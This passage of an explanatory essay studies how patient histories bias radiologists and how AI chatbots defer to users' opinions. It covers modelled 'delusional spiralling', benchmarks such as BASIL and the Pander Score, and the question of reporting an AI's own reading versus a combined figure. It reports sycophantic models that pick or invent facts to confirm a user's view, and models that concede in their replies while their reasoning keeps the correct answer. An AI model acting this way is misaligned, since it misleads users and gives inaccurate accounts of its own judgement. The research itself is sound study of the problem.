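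The review by Castillo's group is inconsistent about this study. Its text lists the study among those in which history significantly improved accuracy, but one of its tables records more false positives and a slight fall in overall performance. The review also leaves out Elmore's study, so its conclusion is probably somewhat too favourable.

### Three ways a history can change a reading

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% from the image alone, and reports pneumonia only when the chance is above 50%. The request form could lead to a report of pneumonia in three ways:

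- It mentions a fever, which, with an invented likelihood ratio of 3, raises the estimate to 56%. The image looks the same as before, but the **prior** is higher.
- It mentions a pain low on the left side. The radiologist **searches** that area again and finds a shadow.
- It mentions that the patient lives many hours from a hospital. A miss would now do more harm, so the radiologist lowers the **threshold** and reports possible pneumonia at 30%.

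Yapp and colleagues think a likely explanation for the gains is that the history changes the radiologist's prior. If histories differ between patients and tend to be right, they improve accuracy even when the radiologist sees nothing new in the image.

Expectations can also come from other patients. Egglin and Feinstein (1996) varied the proportion of cases showing a blood clot in a series of lung angiograms (X-ray images of blood vessels). When the proportion rose from 20% to 60%, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 60% to 75%. Someone who has just seen many clots has some reason to expect another if the cases come from the same clinic. An AI model that has read ten abnormal X-rays in one conversation may also become more likely to call the eleventh abnormal. This makes sense if the X-rays come from one ward, but not if the user picked them from a textbook.

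Littlefair and colleagues, in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, tested expectation more directly. They asked 33 radiologists to look for lung nodules on 47 chest X-rays, ten of which showed a nodule. Each radiologist read the set twice, under two of three conditions: told that the patients had previously had cancer, told that they were applying for visas, or told nothing about them. Ten radiologists were given both the cancer and visa descriptions. Their median specificity was 70% for "visa applicants" and 54% for "previous cancer", and eight of the ten had a lower specificity under the cancer description. One of them correctly cleared 27 of the 37 normal images when told they came from visa applicants, but only eight when told they came from patients with previous cancer.

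The radiologists' overall ability to tell images with nodules from those without did not change significantly. This makes sense because every image in the set had the same description, so the description could not help them. There were no significant differences in the other two comparisons, each between a description and no history, so the effect may appear only when expectations differ greatly.

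Littlefair's result could also come from a lower threshold. A previous cancer makes a new nodule more probable, but it may also make missing one seem worse. Similarly, with Elmore's alerting histories, a radiologist may order more tests for a woman with a lump because cancer is more likely or because overlooking it would be harder to excuse. Elmore says the radiologists' "level of diagnostic suspicion" changed, which could mean either. Her result is the best evidence here for a changed threshold, because the recommendations shifted while accuracy stayed the same, but it isn't conclusive. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to ask for a probability as well as a decision, as Agarwal and colleagues did with radiologists and Yamin and Fernandes's group did with language models.

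Radiologists often miss abnormalities that are obvious once someone points them out. Chilcote describes eye-tracking studies in which readers left parts of each image unexamined, and different readers left out different parts. A patient's history can direct them to the right part of the image.

Rickett and colleagues tested this with two emergency doctors and five radiologists. Each read 50 sets of X-rays, 30 with subtle fractures and 20 without injury. Knowing exactly where the patient felt pain raised the share of correct diagnoses from 72.3% to 80.3%. The improvement came entirely from the fracture cases, where the share rose from 68.1% to 81.4%. These figures imply that the readers were right about the uninjured patients in 110 of 140 readings, whether or not they knew where the pain was. If they had only become more willing to report a fracture, they would have raised more false alarms,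 so they very probably found fractures they would otherwise have missed.

Sarwar and colleagues (2014) had a similar result with a drawing that marked where a patient's foot hurt. According to Castillo's review, the drawing raised sensitivity from 67% to 73% without reducing specificity, and readers took slightly less time. Cooperstein's more general histories made no difference, perhaps because they gave readers less idea of where to look. Berbaum and colleagues (1994) found that a history improved detection only when readers received it before they looked at the image.

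But looking harder doesn't always improve accuracy. Littlefair's group describes an experiment in which Reed and colleagues (2011) told 22 radiologists that nine, 15 or 22 of the same 30 X-rays contained nodules. The true number was 15. When radiologists expected more nodules, they spent longer on each image and looked at more points, but their accuracy hardly changed.

A hint can also move attention away from other areas. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologic Decision Making Affected by Outcomes Knowledge* (2016) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 40 chest X-rays. Two weeks later they saw the same images with a note that doctors had found a lung tumour in every patient six months after the X-ray. They then raised more false alarms in the part of the lung concerned and fewer elsewhere. Their accuracy for each patient as a whole stayed the same.

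A user's hint can also help an AI model search, but only if the model can look again. "Check behind the heart" is useful to a model that can enlarge that part of the X-ray, but not to one that has only a written description of the image.

| What the history changes | Best evidence | Counterpart in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | Egglin and Feinstein; Littlefair and colleagues, though the threshold may have moved too | The model changes its probability because of a fact or a credible opinion |
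| The search | Rickett and colleagues | The model checks part of the image, or a step in its reasoning, that it had overlooked |
| The threshold | Elmore, though the prior may have moved too | The model changes its advice, but not its probability, because a mistake would cost this user more |

A history can also change what a radiologist thinks is worth mentioning. Aubin and colleagues (2010) gave six neuroradiologists 79 MRI scans of the neck, 39 of which showed an unusually placed vertebral artery, a vessel that a surgeon could injure. The radiologists never described the artery when the request listed only symptoms (Becker's Spine Review, *Study recommends surgeons ask radiologists to report on vertebral arteries in MRIs*). When the request included a question about the artery and a definition of the abnormality, they described it every time, according to Castillo's review. They may well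 have seen it the first time and thought it irrelevant. So a model that mentions a finding only after the user asks about it isn't necessarily deferring to the user. One would have to check whether the model gives the same answer to a neutral question, such as "Is the artery in its usual place?"

### The closest match to a stated belief

Most of these histories consist of facts, such as a fever, a lump or the site of a pain. Schön and colleagues deleted suspected diagnoses from the requests, and Houssami and colleagues withheld how strongly the examining doctor suspected cancer. Their results therefore apply more to a user who writes "She is taking 28 breaths a minute" than to one who writes "I think it is pneumonia".

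Berbaum's group ran the experiments in which the patient history is most like a bare opinion. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986) treated the history as a suggested diagnosis. Six readers went through 43 chest X-rays three times, with and without prompts that named a type of abnormality. Correct prompts helped them detect that abnormality. Plausible but incorrect prompts led to very few false positives, and the readers still reported the abnormalities that were present as accurately as without a prompt. The researchers concluded that a suitable history improves radiologists' perception as well as their decisions.

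If this result is right, the radiologists used the suggestion roughly as an AI model should use an opinion it can check. They looked for what the other person suspected and reported it only if they found it. A second study from 1988, with six readers and 44 X-rays, found that a tentative diagnosis helped with complex abnormalities but not with simple nodules, perhaps because readers were already looking for nodules.

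The evidence is weak, however. Castillo and colleagues scored the 1986 study two out of nine for quality and excluded it from their conclusions because they thought it was unclear about cause and effect and measured outcomes unreliably. It also conflicts with the studies by Babcook and by Doubilet and Herman, in which readers did report findings that a misleading history had suggested. The results may differ because some suggestions are easier to check against the image than others. Babcook's team deliberately chose borderline images, in which nothing could clearly refute the history. If ease of checking does explain the difference, a user's wrong opinion will do the most harm when the image is ambiguous, which is also when a correct opinion would be most useful.

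None of these experiments varied who held the opinion, for example by attributing it to a consultant or a student. They also gave the radiologists no reason to please whoever had supplied the history. The studies can therefore show people giving information too much weight, but not people agreeing to win approval, which researchers suspect is one reason AI models agree with users.

The conditions were also artificial. About half of Song's patients had an abnormality, and 18% of Elmore's had cancer, far more than a radiologist would see in routine screening. No patient would be harmed by a mistake, so the readers may have used different thresholds than they do at work. Yapp and colleagues recommend that future studies include the full range of healthy and diseased patients, balance the order of the readings, and penalise readers who mark the wrong place.

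Loy and Irwig asked researchers to measure how accurate the histories themselves are. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether a radiologist who raises a probability estimate from 30% to 60% after reading a request form has raised it too far.

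## Reporting one's own reading or a combined judgement

A model that updates its estimate correctly on a user's belief can still mislead that user. Suppose the doctor has examined the patient and says "I think it is pneumonia", and the model correctly raises its estimate from 30% to 63%. It replies, "The chance of pneumonia is about 63%." The doctor assumes that this figure comes from the X-ray alone, so she adjusts it for what she learned from her examination. Multiplying odds of 12 to 7 by her likelihood ratio of 4 gives 48 to 7, or 87%. She has counted her examination twice, because the model's figure already included it. If she gives a risky drug only when the chance is above 75%, she will give it to this patient even though the evidence supports only 63%.

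If the model had reported its own reading of 30%, the same calculation would have taken her to 63%. But a doctor who adopted the model's figure would stay at 30% and ignore her own examination.

| The model reports | The doctor accepts the figure | The doctor adds her own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reading, 30% | 30%, which leaves out her examination | 63%, which is correct |
| The combined judgement, 63% | 63%, which is correct | 87%, which counts her examination twice |

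So the best single figure to report depends on what the user will do with it, which the model usually doesn't know.

Doctors face the same problem with each other's reports. *When Algorithmic Predictions Use Human-Generated Data* describes a physician who decides whether a woman needs follow-up based on her risk factors and a radiologist's assessment of her mammogram. If the risk factors already influenced the radiologist's assessment, the physician may count them twice.

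### Scoring the user and the model together

If a company decides whether its model should use people's opinions by comparing the model's accuracy with and without them, it rewards copying. A model, like a radiologist, could reach an AUC of 0.80 just by repeating the doctor's opinion, but she already had that opinion, so the two of them together would still have an AUC of 0.80. Suppose the model instead gave her its own, weaker reading, with an invented hit rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 30%, and its mistakes were independent of hers. If she combined that reading with her opinion correctly, they would reach an AUC of 0.86.

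*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* applies this reasoning to women with breast symptoms who had a mammogram and an ultrasound scan. When radiologists read the ultrasound with the mammogram on view, their AUC was 4.6% higher than when they read it without. The difference was much smaller once the researchers combined the mammogram result with each ultrasound reading, using simple decision rules and logistic regression, which estimates how much weight to give each source. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from information that anyone with the mammogram already had.

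The doctor treating the patient has both results, so the patient depends on their combined accuracy. Similarly, the fairest test of an AI model that gives advice is how accurate its users are after reading its answer.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general theory. It defines the effect of an AI system's advice as the value of what the advice adds to the person's own information, minus the harm from using it badly. The main example of bad use is treating the advice as independent when it partly rests on evidence the person already has. If little of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, even someone who makes this mistake gains from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, either the person or the AI should decide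 alone.

In their theory, the overlap comes from shared sources, such as the same test results, and changes little as the AI improves. But a model that takes the user's opinion into account before answering increases the overlap. Its answers may become more accurate, but a user who doesn't know that they partly reflect their own opinion could make worse decisions than before.

### What radiologists do with an AI's prediction

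The theory matters only if people ignore overlap. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray, and they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray to estimate the probability of each of several conditions, and the researchers told the radiologists this.

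Most of the radiologists read 15 different patients under each of the four conditions. A second group of 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. A third group of 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. To decide whether a medical condition was present, the researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen both the image and the history. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and that verdict, counted as 1 if the condition was present and 0 if not.

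The clinical history reduced the average error by 4.0%, or just under one percentage point. The experts had also used the history, so some of this gain may come from the two groups having the same information. The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce the average error, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and the radiologists moved their estimates 18.3% closer to its predictions. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 on its own, and the best possible combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88.

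Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gain to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen in the image. Underweighting the prediction would only have made the gain smaller, but treating it as independent can push an estimate in the wrong direction.

For example, suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist estimates a 60% chance of it from an image, while the AI estimates 30% from the same image. Taken alone, the AI's estimate looks like evidence for the condition because it is well above 10%, and combining it with the radiologist's as independent evidence would raise hers to 85%. But the AI's estimate is lower than hers and based on the same image, which is normally a reason to lower her estimate. Even if she gave the AI's estimate only a quarter of the proper weight, as these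 radiologists roughly did, hers would still rise to about 68%.

The researchers sorted readings by what would happen to someone who ignored the overlap, then checked how the AI had affected the radiologists' actual errors.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than the evidence supports | 24.7% | Down by 0.111 |
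| Moves the right way, but possibly too far | 53.8% | Up by 0.033 |
| Moves the wrong way | 21.5% | Up by 0.043 |

The one improvement and the two losses almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares, which fits the lack of an average gain. The AI helped most when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues did not include their model of how radiologists combine evidence in their registered plan, although it fits the data much better than the alternatives they tried. CheXpert is an image classifier from 2019 that gives only probabilities, and they leave open whether generative AI would have the same effect.

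Their estimates can still give a rough idea of what the doctor in the running example might do. If she gave the model's figure as little weight as these radiologists gave the AI's, and her own examination full weight, she would reach 82% after hearing "63%" and 76% after hearing "30%". Hearing the model's own reading of 30% would therefore leave her closer to the correct 63%, but still well above it.

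One response is to have people and AI judge cases separately. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray for one of the conditions, given the AI's prediction. Even if missing a case was very harmful, the best plan left about half of the patients to the AI alone and sent most of the others to a radiologist working without the AI.

Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested another way to combine a person's judgement with an AI's. The person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this was more accurate than letting a person accept or reject the AI's advice. Berger concludes that people are not good enough at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Judging separately still almost always did better when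 the AI explained its judgement.

A chatbot user seldom has a second person available. The method also depends on agreement between the AI and the first person being evidence that their answer is right. If the AI sees the first person's opinion and moves towards it, more wrong answers will pass without the second person looking at them.

### Image first or history first

Radiologists can also protect their own reading by reaching a preliminary conclusion from the mammogram before they read the history. Elmore's team, which had found that histories changed recommendations without improving accuracy, gave this advice in the University of Washington press release. The team thought this approach might prevent some of the extra tests that an alerting history prompts in women without cancer. But it also wanted the history to be available in every case, partly because a lump or other symptom helps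 the radiologist choose further views. *Let us talk about mistakes* similarly advises radiologists to form their own impression before looking at computer findings or other people's reports.

Berbaum's 1994 experiment suggests that this protection lowers accuracy. Nine readers examined 64 children's chest and abdominal X-rays three times. According to the review by Castillo and colleagues, their accuracy was 0.745 when they read the history before the image, 0.693 when they read it afterwards, and 0.675 without it. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

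The first two conditions gave readers the same information, so the history's value as evidence about the diagnosis can't explain the gap between 0.745 and 0.693. Most likely, readers who knew the history searched the image differently. Readers may also have been reluctant to revise an earlier conclusion. However, the histories were appropriate to the images, so the experiment measured the benefit of good guidance without testing how much harm bad guidance would do.

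Mehmet Ayvaci's group studied the question with a mathematical model of mammography. INFORMS's *Breast Cancer Diagnosis, Mammography Readings Improved by Considering Patient Risk Profile* (2014) describes the three procedures they compared. The radiologist could read the mammogram alone, consult the woman's risk profile (her age, family history and so on) after reading it, or consult the profile while reading it. The group combined the profile and the mammogram as a weighted average of probabilities. With good timing and weighting, the profile reduced missed cancers by 3.7% and false positives by 3.23%.

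These figures come from calculations on a clinical dataset, not from radiologists who tried the three procedures. The later paper, *Timing the Use of Breast Cancer Risk Information in Biopsy Decision-Making* (2017), concludes that the benefit depends on how much weight the profile gets and how far it biases the reading. It calls for experiments to measure both, and suggests that until then radiologists might at least all use the same order.

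Forensic scientists have gone further in controlling the order in which examiners see evidence. In linear sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner first describes the print from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the examiner then compares the two prints, but can make only limited changes to the first description and must record them. This prevents circular reasoning, in which the examiner sees a feature in a blurred print because the suspect's print has it, then counts that feature as a match. *Biased and Biasing* connects the FBI laboratory's move towards such a procedure with its wrongful identification of Brandon Mayfield. Official investigators found that circular reasoning had contributed to that error.

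*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that covers other kinds of evidence. Examiners still begin with the evidence itself, then receive further information in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. The method is harder to use when the examiner has to find the evidence first, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* reports that it remains unclear how investigators could use it at a crime scene. A fingerprint examiner has the whole print in view, but someone searching a house may need to know what happened to know where to look. A chest X-ray is somewhere between the two, since all of it is visible but readers still miss parts of it.

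An AI model can avoid much of this trade-off by reading the X-ray twice in separate runs, first without the user's message and then with it. The user's opinion can't influence the first reading, and the second can still benefit from any hint in the message.

The model then has to decide what belongs in its own reading. Suppose the first run gives 30%. The doctor's message says to look behind the heart, where the model finds a faint shadow that would raise its estimate to 50%, no matter who pointed it out. The shadow belongs in the model's own reading because it is evidence from the image, even though the doctor's hint led to it. Her examination, if independent of the shadow, would then raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. But the model may see a shadow only because she expects one, as Babcook's radiologists apparently did with signs of bronchiolitis. The model could check by asking a fresh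 copy of itself a neutral question about that part of the image.

### Users who talk to an agreeing chatbot

In a long conversation, a user can count her own opinion as evidence many times. She states a view, the chatbot's reply reflects it, she becomes more confident, and her next message influences the next reply. Two groups of researchers have modelled this process with users who apply Bayes' rule, to see whether careful reasoning would protect them.

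Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, imagine a user who starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which is true in their model. In each round she states a view, chosen at random with probability equal to her current belief in it. The bot privately draws two facts, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time. An impartial bot tells her one of them at random. A sycophantic bot tells her whatever most supports the view she just stated, inventing it if necessary. She believes the bot is impartial, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are safe by 1.5.

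The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. This was very rare with an impartial bot and significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations. A bot that invented facts at random, without regard to the user's views, misled her less often, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that caused by false information.

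Chandra and colleagues put the rate of sycophantic replies in leading models at roughly 50% to 70%, based on SycEval. That is probably too high, because SycEval also counts corrections as sycophantic.

They then stopped the bot from inventing anything, so it could only choose which of its two true facts to mention. The user went wrong less often, but the rate still rose with sycophancy. With the paper's figures, if she says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports her, and a bot that always agrees will mention that one. She thinks she would hear such a fact only 40% of the time if vaccines were safe. Given how the bot chooses, a supporting fact should multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by only about 1.3. A contrary fact should divide them by 2.25, because the bot mentions one only when neither fact supports her. She uses 1.5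 for both. Once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, each round moves her further from the truth on average.

Warning users that a bot may be sycophantic helps, but doesn't remove the problem. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows this and estimates how sycophantic the bot is from its replies. She went wrong much less often than an unwarned user. When the bot could invent facts, she was still significantly worse off than with an impartial bot if between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the bot agreed so constantly that she could tell it was sycophantic. A bot that only selected true facts was harder to detect, and misled her more often than one that invented facts.

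The remaining risk to this user is small. Someone who starts at 50% and has a correct picture of the bots she might meet can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over those bots. But chatbots have so many users that even a small rate could affect many people, and few users reason as well as she does.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a user who is trying to discover a rule and tells the chatbot her best guess. The chatbot gives her examples that fit the guess, and she takes them as a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average over many such users, beliefs don't move towards the truth. Each user picks a guess in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, so the examples she gets back are, on average, what her existing beliefs would predict. Yet each user grows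 more confident in the guess she picked. If 70% of people start with one guess and 30% with another, they may end up divided in the same proportions but nearly certain of their guesses.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and how confident they were in it, and the chatbot showed them a new sequence. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

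| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to praise their thinking, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The ordinary chatbot was therefore about as unhelpful as the one told to confirm people's guesses. In the groups where the researchers controlled the sequences, every sequence followed the rule. The chatbots that confirmed people's guesses misled them by leaving out sequences such as 8, 2, 14, which would have ruled out "increases by two".

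The evidence is stronger for effects on confidence than on discovery. Contradicting a guess and confirming it did not lead to significantly different discovery rates, though the difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot was statistically significant. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, which may have inflated its result, but probably not by enough to explain a fivefold difference. A number puzzle also has much lower stakes than a diagnosis or a political belief.

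In both studies, users make the same mistake as the doctor who reached 87%. They treat a reply that depended on their own statement as if it were independent. The doctor made this mistake even though her model had updated correctly, so eliminating sycophancy would not be enough to prevent it.

### Giving both figures

The model could instead report its own reading, the combined judgement and the reason for the difference. It might tell the doctor, "From the X-ray alone, I would put the chance of pneumonia at about 30%. Your examination findings raise that to about 63%. The increase comes entirely from what you told me, so adding those findings again would count them twice." She can use the 63% directly, or check it by combining the 30% with her own evidence, which should give the same result.

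Giving the reason also lets her correct the model. If her opinion came from the same X-ray and not from an examination, she can tell the model that it assumed too much. Deference is also easier to notice when the reply shows how much the model changed its estimate. A model that gave the guessing patient figures of 30% and 63% would have to name something in his message that justified the increase, and his message contains no such thing. This requirement resembles the forensic examiner's duty to record what changed after seeing the suspect's print.

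When the evidence is selected, the model should mention the strongest evidence against the user's view as well as giving the two figures. If it chose its examples to fit the user's view, it should say so.

The first figure is only useful if the user's opinion did not influence it. A model that has already read "I think it is pneumonia" may report 45% as its own reading when it would otherwise have given 30%. A separate run without the opinion avoids this but takes extra time and computing power. A person or another model must also remove the opinion from the message while leaving the facts, which is easy with "She is taking 28 breaths a minute, and I think it is pneumonia" but harder with "How long will her pneumonia last?", where the belief is part of the question. The model's account of what changed the second figure could also be wrong, and training a model to give both figures accurately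 is a separate problem.

Users may not handle two figures well either. The radiologists in Agarwal's study knew that the AI had used only the X-ray, but still treated its prediction as independent of their own reading of that X-ray. Telling people where a figure comes from may therefore not help much unless the model also does the calculation for them. Even then, the doctor might average 30% and 63%, or choose whichever is closer to what she already thought. None of these experiments tested a reply with two figures. A researcher could do so by giving some users the model's own reading, others the combined judgement and others both, and comparing the accuracy of their final estimates.

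For many people, one figure is enough. A frightened patient who wants to know whether to see a doctor tonight needs the combined judgement and some advice. If his own opinion added nothing, the two figures are the same. Giving both matters most when someone else will use the answer. If the model's reply goes into the patient's notes beside the doctor's opinion, a specialist who reads "63%" may count the doctor's examination twice, just as the doctor did. The notes should give the 30% from the X-ray separately and label the 63% as already including the examination.

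## Measuring how far an answer follows the user

The simplest test of sycophancy is to ask a model the same question twice, adding a user's opinion the second time, and count how often the answer changes. This test treats a change as a fault even when the opinion justifies it, as when the user is a doctor who has examined the patient. It also misses deference that is too small to change the answer, such as a slight shift toward a patient's guess.

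Other tests measure lost accuracy instead. They need questions with known answers, which excludes most questions about morality or the future. They also usually include only wrong opinions, so a model that ignores every user's opinion gets a perfect score. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) used a language model to play a persistent but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 test items contained a false assumption, and half were unethical requests. All seven models tested gave in more often as the conversation went on, so shorter tests underestimate how often models give in. Emotional appeals were most strongly associated with giving in.

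When Huang could read a model's reasoning, the reasoning often still contained the correct position even though the model had conceded in its reply. This is better evidence of deference than a changed answer alone, because a model the user had persuaded would probably have reasoned differently too. But the test can't show whether a model that held out for 25 turns would also have held out against a user who was right.

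### Comparing the user with a stranger

Atwell and colleagues designed their method, BASIL, to separate deference to the user from a reasonable response to information. They ask a model for a probability under three conditions. Adapted to the running example, their prompts would be:

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the question |
|---|---|
| No opinion | "Suppose we know that the patient is taking 28 breaths a minute." |
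| A third party's opinion | "Maria believes it is pneumonia because the patient is taking 28 breaths a minute." |
| The user's opinion | "I believe it is pneumonia because the patient is taking 28 breaths a minute." |

The real questions were about how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether some behaviour was socially acceptable. For the first two kinds, a language model wrote the evidence, such as "both speakers are willing to compromise" for a negotiation that might end in a deal. For questions about social acceptability, the evidence was the country where the behaviour took place. The third party had a common first name, chosen at random.

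The first measure is the change in log-odds between two conditions. For the effect of the user in particular, it is

user-specific shift = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the third party's opinion

If a model gives 40% when Maria holds the belief and 50% when the user does, the shift is 0.41. The table gives the average shifts that Atwell and colleagues found when they asked each model directly for a percentage. The last column shows how the user-specific shift would change an estimate of 30%, assuming natural logarithms.

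| Model | Third party's opinion compared with none | User's opinion compared with a third party's | An estimate of 30% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 38% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 31% |

All six models moved further towards a belief when the user held it. The two small Llama models responded almost entirely to the user, while GPT-4o mini responded mostly to somebody holding the belief. Comparing only the first and last conditions would not have shown this difference.

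The sizes of the shifts are less certain than their direction. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, the user-specific shift fell from 1.163 to 0.350 for Llama 3.2 1B and rose from 0.069 to 0.115 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing "believes" to "is pretty sure" also raised the shift for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.86.

### Comparing the model with its own probabilities

The second measure checks whether a model's answer fits its other stated probabilities. Atwell and colleagues ask the model, in separate prompts, how probable the outcome is without the evidence, how probable the evidence is if the outcome occurs, and how probable the evidence is if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the answer the model should reach:

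target = P(evidence if true) × prior ÷ [P(evidence if true) × prior + P(evidence if false) × (1 − prior)]

Suppose the model gives pneumonia a 30% probability and estimates that 60% of patients with pneumonia breathe this fast, compared with 20% of those without it. Its target is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%. If it answers 45% after being given the breathing rate, it has under-updated by 11 points.

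To summarise many questions, the researchers square each gap between answer and target, average the squares and take the square root. This is the root mean square error, or RMSE. The effect of the user's opinion is then

change in error = RMSE with the user's opinion − RMSE without it

If the user's opinion raises the model's answer from 45% to 60%, the error falls from 11 points to 4. If the model has already over-updated to 70% and the user's opinion raises its answer to 80%, the error rises from 14 points to 24. The results followed this pattern. For Llama 3.2 3B, the user's opinion raised the error by about 21 points where the model had already over-updated and lowered it by about 9 where it had under-updated. Across all questions, the error rose by about 4 points.

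Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Atwell and colleagues looked at cases in which the user's opinion raised the model's answer, so an answer that was already too high had to get worse. An answer that was too low could have overshot and ended up further off, but on average these errors fell. The measure is still useful because it shows that a low overall error doesn't rule out deference. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the user's opinion changed the overall error by less than half a point, but it raised the error by about 3 points in cases of over-updating and lowered it by about 9 in cases of under-updating.

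The models were also far from their targets before anyone gave an opinion, with errors ranging from about 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. In about 17% of cases, the model's own figures implied a target of exactly 0% or 100%, which is rarely sensible for questions like these. A model can also meet its target and still be wrong, because the target depends on the model's own estimates. If its estimate of how common fast breathing is among healthy people is far off, its target will be wrong too.

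### What the two measures assume

Atwell and colleagues say that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, but their target gives it no weight. The formula includes only the prior and the evidence, not who believes what, so the target is the same in all three conditions. In the example, it stays at 56% whether the speaker is the doctor or the frightened patient. If the doctor's examination adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 beyond what the breathing rate shows, the right answer is 84%. By this method, a model that gave that answer would be 28 points off.

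This problem is less serious than it sounds because of how the prompts are worded. The speaker says "I believe it is pneumonia because the patient is taking 28 breaths a minute", and the model has already taken the breathing rate into account. If that is the speaker's only reason, the opinion adds little beyond a second judgement of how much the breathing rate matters. The target is therefore roughly right for these prompts, but it would be wrong for a user who knew something else. Atwell and colleagues also use their measure to train models, so the training has the same limitation.

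One could correct the target by adding a term for the opinion:

target odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the evidence × likelihood ratio of the opinion, given that evidence

The model could supply the last ratio by estimating how often this user would state the belief if it were true and if it were false. But a model that rated all its users as very reliable could defer to everyone and still give answers consistent with its estimates. To detect this, a researcher has to know how reliable the users actually are.

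A second weakness of the prompts is that adding an opinion also makes the evidence less certain. In the condition without an opinion, the model is to suppose that "we know" the breathing rate. In the other two, the breathing rate appears only as somebody's reason, which a model may reasonably doubt. This could explain why the third party's opinion slightly lowered the Llama models' estimates. Atwell and colleagues also tried prompts that kept "Suppose we know" and stated the belief in a separate sentence, which is a cleaner comparison. But those prompts required models to estimate how many times out of ten they would give a certain answer, and the replies were so inconsistent that the paper focuses on the other methods.

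Comparing the user with the third party avoids this problem because both give the evidence as their reason. It assumes instead that the two are equally well informed, which is reasonable when one is "I" and the other is a random first name such as "Maria". In a real conversation, one of them may know more, and the model should change its answer more for that person. The user may have examined a patient Maria has only heard about, or Maria may be the consultant and the user the patient.

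The third party may not be a neutral control either. Atwell and colleagues suggest that a user who mentions only one person's opinion may be hinting at their own. If so, some of the movement towards Maria's view is deference to the user, and subtracting it understates the user-specific shift. A small user-specific shift also doesn't show that a model handles opinions well, because a model whose answers move equally towards anyone's opinion would have a shift of zero.

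### The Pander Score

Botas and colleagues measure how far a model's ordinary replies follow the user, without asking the model for a number. They wrote 349 claims on seven subjects, including history, nutrition, politics and the paranormal. Two language models wrote about 32 messages for each claim, as if from users who doubted it, were neutral or believed it. One user might call the flat-earth theory nonsense, while another asks how to explain to friends that the earth is flat.

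Two other prompts set the same pair of models to work as judges. They estimate from a message how strongly the user seems to believe the claim, and from a reply how strongly the model seems to believe it. To make the second estimate concrete, a judge imagines a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true, and asks what price would seem fair to someone who had sincerely written the reply. For each claim, the researchers then fit a straight line:

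log-odds of the model's expressed belief = constant + β × log-odds of the user's apparent belief

The Pander Score is the average slope β, multiplied by 100. Suppose a model expresses a 30% belief in a claim to a user who seems 20% sure of it. To a user who seems 80% sure, it would express about 34% with a score of 7, 48% with a score of 28, and 75% with a score of 70. The constant accounts for the model's general belief in the claim, so the researchers don't need to know whether the claim is true.

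Botas and colleagues published scores for 18 models in August 2026. They scored conversational messages, which mostly ask a question, separately from instructional ones, which mostly set a task. The table shows scores for seven models that were flagships at the time.

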